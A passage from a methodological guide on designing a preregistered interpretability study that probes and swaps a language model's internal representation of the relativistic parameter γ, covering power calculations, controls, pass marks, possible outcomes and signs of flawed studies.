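A correlation of 0.3 means that the difference in γ accounts for 9% of the variation in the change. A target this low is reasonable because a network may contain other copies of γ that the swap does not change. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 would take about 780 pairs.

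The researcher does not know which layer to use, so the plan is to test every second layer from the 3rd to the 61st, 30 in all. At the 5% level, we would expect one or two layers to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.17% for each layer. This raises z₁ to 3.14 and the number of pairs required to about 170.

Even 170 pairs are too few for this claim, because the swap has to work for all three phenomena. If each test independently has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, all three succeed only about half the time. With 225 pairs per phenomenon, all three succeed 80% of the time.

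Distinguishing γ from a general correction takes far more pairs. Under the claim, the perihelion should move 1.33 times as many points as light, but under one version of the correction hypothesis, both should move the same number. If the correlations are only 0.3, detecting this difference with 80% power takes roughly 1,900 pairs per phenomenon. The plan therefore reserves 2,000 fresh pairs for each phenomenon, to be used only at a layer that has passed the earlier tests.

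These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Twenty prompts can be combined into 190 different pairs, but each prompt then appears in 19 of them. Suppose the model answers 60 to one prompt whatever the researcher does to its activations, perhaps because of an odd phrase. Every pair with that prompt as its base will show no change, and the calculations will count these results as separate observations even though they have the same cause. Running the same pair again adds no information either, since the same activations give the same probabilities.

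Reusing a story with new numbers causes a milder version of the problem. If 225 pairs came from 15 stories, with 15 pairs each, and results within a story had a correlation of 0.1, they would give only as much information as 225/(1 + 14 × 0.1), or about 94, independent pairs. In this plan, every pair has its own story and no prompt appears twice. Another language model can write the stories, a script can insert the numbers, and a person can check a sample.

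Probes also need enough data. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, recommend running a small pilot study to estimate how much more data to collect. Their method compares probes that sort text into categories, so it doesn't give a sample size for a probe that estimates γ. The researcher can still train pilot probes on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 problems and add more if the score is still rising.

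### The steps

1. **Write the problems.** For each phenomenon, write 1,000 training problems, 225 test pairs and the 2,000 reserve pairs. Write the pilot problems separately, and discard them after the pilot.
2. **Check that the model can do the task.** Run the test problems without any swap and divide each answer by the value in our universe. These ratios must follow the correct ones. A model that simply repeats the 60 from the prompt will fail.
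3. **Train the probes.** At each of the 30 layers, train three linear probes on the activations at the last token. Each probe learns from two phenomena and leaves out the third. Train control probes on the numbers and words of the prompt, and on an untrained copy of the network.
4. **Swap the values.** Apply each probe's direction to the test pairs, at every token from the clue onwards. Give the base and the donor different values for our universe. If the base has γ = 0.7 and 60 units and the donor has γ = 1.3 and 40 units, a successful swap changes the answer about light from 51 to 69. The donor's own answer is 46, so an answer near 46 would mean that the swap had transferred the answer instead of γ.
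5. **Repeat the search with controls.** Run the whole search over 30 layers with 20 sets of probes trained on shuffled values of γ, and again with 20 sets of random directions. Make the random edits as large as the real ones. Together with the real search, this takes about 830,000 short runs of the model on the left-out phenomena.
6. **Ask questions that should not change.** One asks for the length of a planet's year. Another says that a sack of grain costs 60 coins here and 30% less there, and asks for its price there. If swapping γ changes the price, the direction carries comparisons in general and has nothing special to do with gravity.
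7. **Run a positive control.** Use the same method to find and swap the value in our universe, such as the 60. The model needs this number for every answer, so a method that cannot find it would probably miss γ too.
8. **Measure the sizes.** If one layer passes for all three phenomena, train a single probe there on all of them and apply it to the reserve pairs. Compare the changes in points.

Step 3 leaves out one phenomenon at a time because a probe trained on light deflection and radar delay could blend two unrelated variables into one direction. A swap along that direction would change both answers even if the network kept the variables separate. But it would not be expected to change the answer about perihelion precession, which was left out of the probe's training.

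In another 50 pairs, the base and the donor differ only in the clue. The researcher uses these pairs to compare swapping the whole layer with swapping γ alone. This comparison is the check, described earlier, for pathways that the network doesn't normally use.

### Fixing the rules beforehand

Preregistration means publishing the predictions, tests and pass marks, with a date, before seeing the results they apply to. Readers can then tell predictions from explanations devised afterwards. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require preregistration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that it is more necessary, not less, when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because cost no longer discourages researchers from trying variations until one works. The argument applies equally here, since a researcher can change the layer, the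 token or the wording in minutes.

A few recent studies of network internals have followed this practice. Agarwal and colleagues chose their layers, directions and pass marks on 1,000 cases, then tested them on 2,253 new ones. They passed 23 of 29 checks and reported the six failures. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) covers three studies of small networks trained on fluid flow. In two of them, Modgil locked the test data in software that would open it only if the registered plan was unchanged. The third required a certain kind of steerable direction to appear in at least four of five networks. It appeared in three, and the paper reports the hypothesis as only partially supported.

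The pass marks for general relativity could be:

| Question | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Can the model do the task? | The model's ratios correlate with the correct ones at 0.5 or more in each phenomenon |
| Does the method work? | Swapping the value in our universe moves the answers, after correction for 30 layers |
| Is γ readable? | In the phenomenon left out, R² is at least 0.5 and at least 0.2 above the best control |
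| Does the model use it? | The swap correlation passes at the 0.17% level, which takes a correlation of about 0.21 with 225 pairs |
| Is it shared? | One layer passes for each phenomenon when the probe leaves that phenomenon out, and its lowest correlation is above the best such result from every control search |
| Is it γ? | Perihelion moves 1.33 times as many points as light, with a 95% interval that excludes 1 and 2 |
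| Is the swap specific? | The year and the price of grain move by less than 2 points on average |

The exact numbers are a matter of judgment, but the researcher must choose them before the test. If the model or the method fails the first two checks, the study is inconclusive. In this situation, *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) records a prediction as unscoreable rather than as a pass or a failure. A 27-billion-weight model could easily fail the first check, because working out 48 from the clue without writing anything down is hard. The researcher would then need to register a new test with a stronger model or easier problems.

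The registration should also state what would void the result and how to treat unplanned changes. Liao and Cao discard a verdict if swaps with shuffled labels or random directions give a correlation clearly different from zero. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) downgrades every claim to "descriptive only" after any recorded departure from the plan. This rule is strict, but it keeps researchers from deciding afterwards that a change was harmless.

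### Four possible outcomes

**All the figures in this table are invented.** Each group of three gives light, radar and perihelion in that order. The R² is the lowest across the three rounds of training.

| Outcome | R² in the phenomenon left out | Swap correlations, phenomenon in the probe's training | Swap correlations, phenomenon left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable but unused | 0.84 | 0.03, −0.05, 0.06 | 0.02, 0.04, −0.03 |
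| Used in one phenomenon only | 0.11 | 0.58, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.05, 0.01, −0.04 |
| Shared across all three | 0.81 | 0.76, 0.73, 0.69 | 0.72, 0.68, 0.65 |
| Nothing found | 0.04 | 0.02, −0.01, 0.05 | −0.03, 0.02, 0.01 |

**Decodable but unused.** The researcher may conclude that the model's activations carry γ in a similar form for all three phenomena, but there is no evidence that the model uses it. Modgil found a comparable case in a fluid network, where the shape of the flow's spectrum could be read almost perfectly from a trained direction, but pushing the activations along that direction had no effect. The model might still use γ through copies elsewhere, as the result for Phi-4 suggests. Swapping the value at many layers at once would be a sensible next experiment, but the researcher should report it as exploratory because this result prompted it.

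**The model uses the variable for one phenomenon only.** The variable affects answers about light, but there is no support for the claim that the phenomena share it. The result fits the hypothesis that the model uses a separate formula for each phenomenon, but doesn't establish it, because no direction changed the answers about radar delay or perihelion precession. The model may handle those two in a form that the probes missed.

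**Shared across all three.** Suppose that on the reserve pairs the model's answer for the perihelion moves 1.31 times as many points as its answer for light, with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 1.40. Suppose also that its answer for radar moves as much as the one for light, and that its answers for the year and the price of grain don't change. These results would support the claim and count against all three rivals. If the ratio were 1.02 instead, the researcher should conclude that the model shares a general relativistic correction. Even a ratio of 1.31 can't rule out three memorised formulas that share one value of γ, so the researcher would still need the earlier test that changes how quickly curvature weakens with distance.

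**Finding nothing** is the weakest result because many different causes could produce it. The model may lack the variable, or it may encode γ in a curved pattern that a linear probe can't follow, spread it over many directions, hold it in layers that the search skipped, or use variables closer to torsion. A positive result is stronger because few accidents could change three kinds of answer by the right amounts without also changing unrelated answers, such as the price of grain.

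A correlation of zero with 225 pairs has a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.13, so the study rules out a larger effect for the directions it tried. The positive control also shows that the method can find something, although the 60 is easier to find because the prompt states it. These results justify concluding only that no linear direction found by these probes, at these 30 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, detectably moved the answers, not that the model does not represent general relativity.

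### What a reviewer should look for

Most of the mistakes that would spoil such a study leave a sign in the paper or its files.

| Mistake | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| The researcher picked the best layer after seeing the test results | The paper reports one layer, and the registration names neither that layer nor a correction for searching |
| Pairs reuse prompts | There are more pairs than half the number of prompts |
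| The probe reads the wording | Its score collapses on new stories, or probes trained on shuffled values do nearly as well |
| The prompt gives γ away | A probe on the numbers and words of the prompt matches the probe on the activations |
| Written reasoning did the work | The saved replies contain more than a number |
| The swap moved a new readout and not the model's own answer | The researchers trained an extra output layer before measuring the effect |
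| The random control was too gentle | The paper doesn't give the size of the edits, or the random ones are smaller |
| The swap damaged the model | Answers about the planet's year or the price of grain move too |
| The swap transferred the donor's answer | Base and donor always have the same value for our universe |
| The pass mark moved | The threshold in the paper differs from the registered one, or the registration is dated after the first test run |
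| The researchers dropped awkward cases | The number of problems in the results is lower than the registered number, with no list of exclusions |
| A null result became a claim of absence | The paper has no positive control and no interval around the zero |
| The conclusion outgrew the test | The title says that the model "understands general relativity", but the experiments cover only γ in weak gravity |
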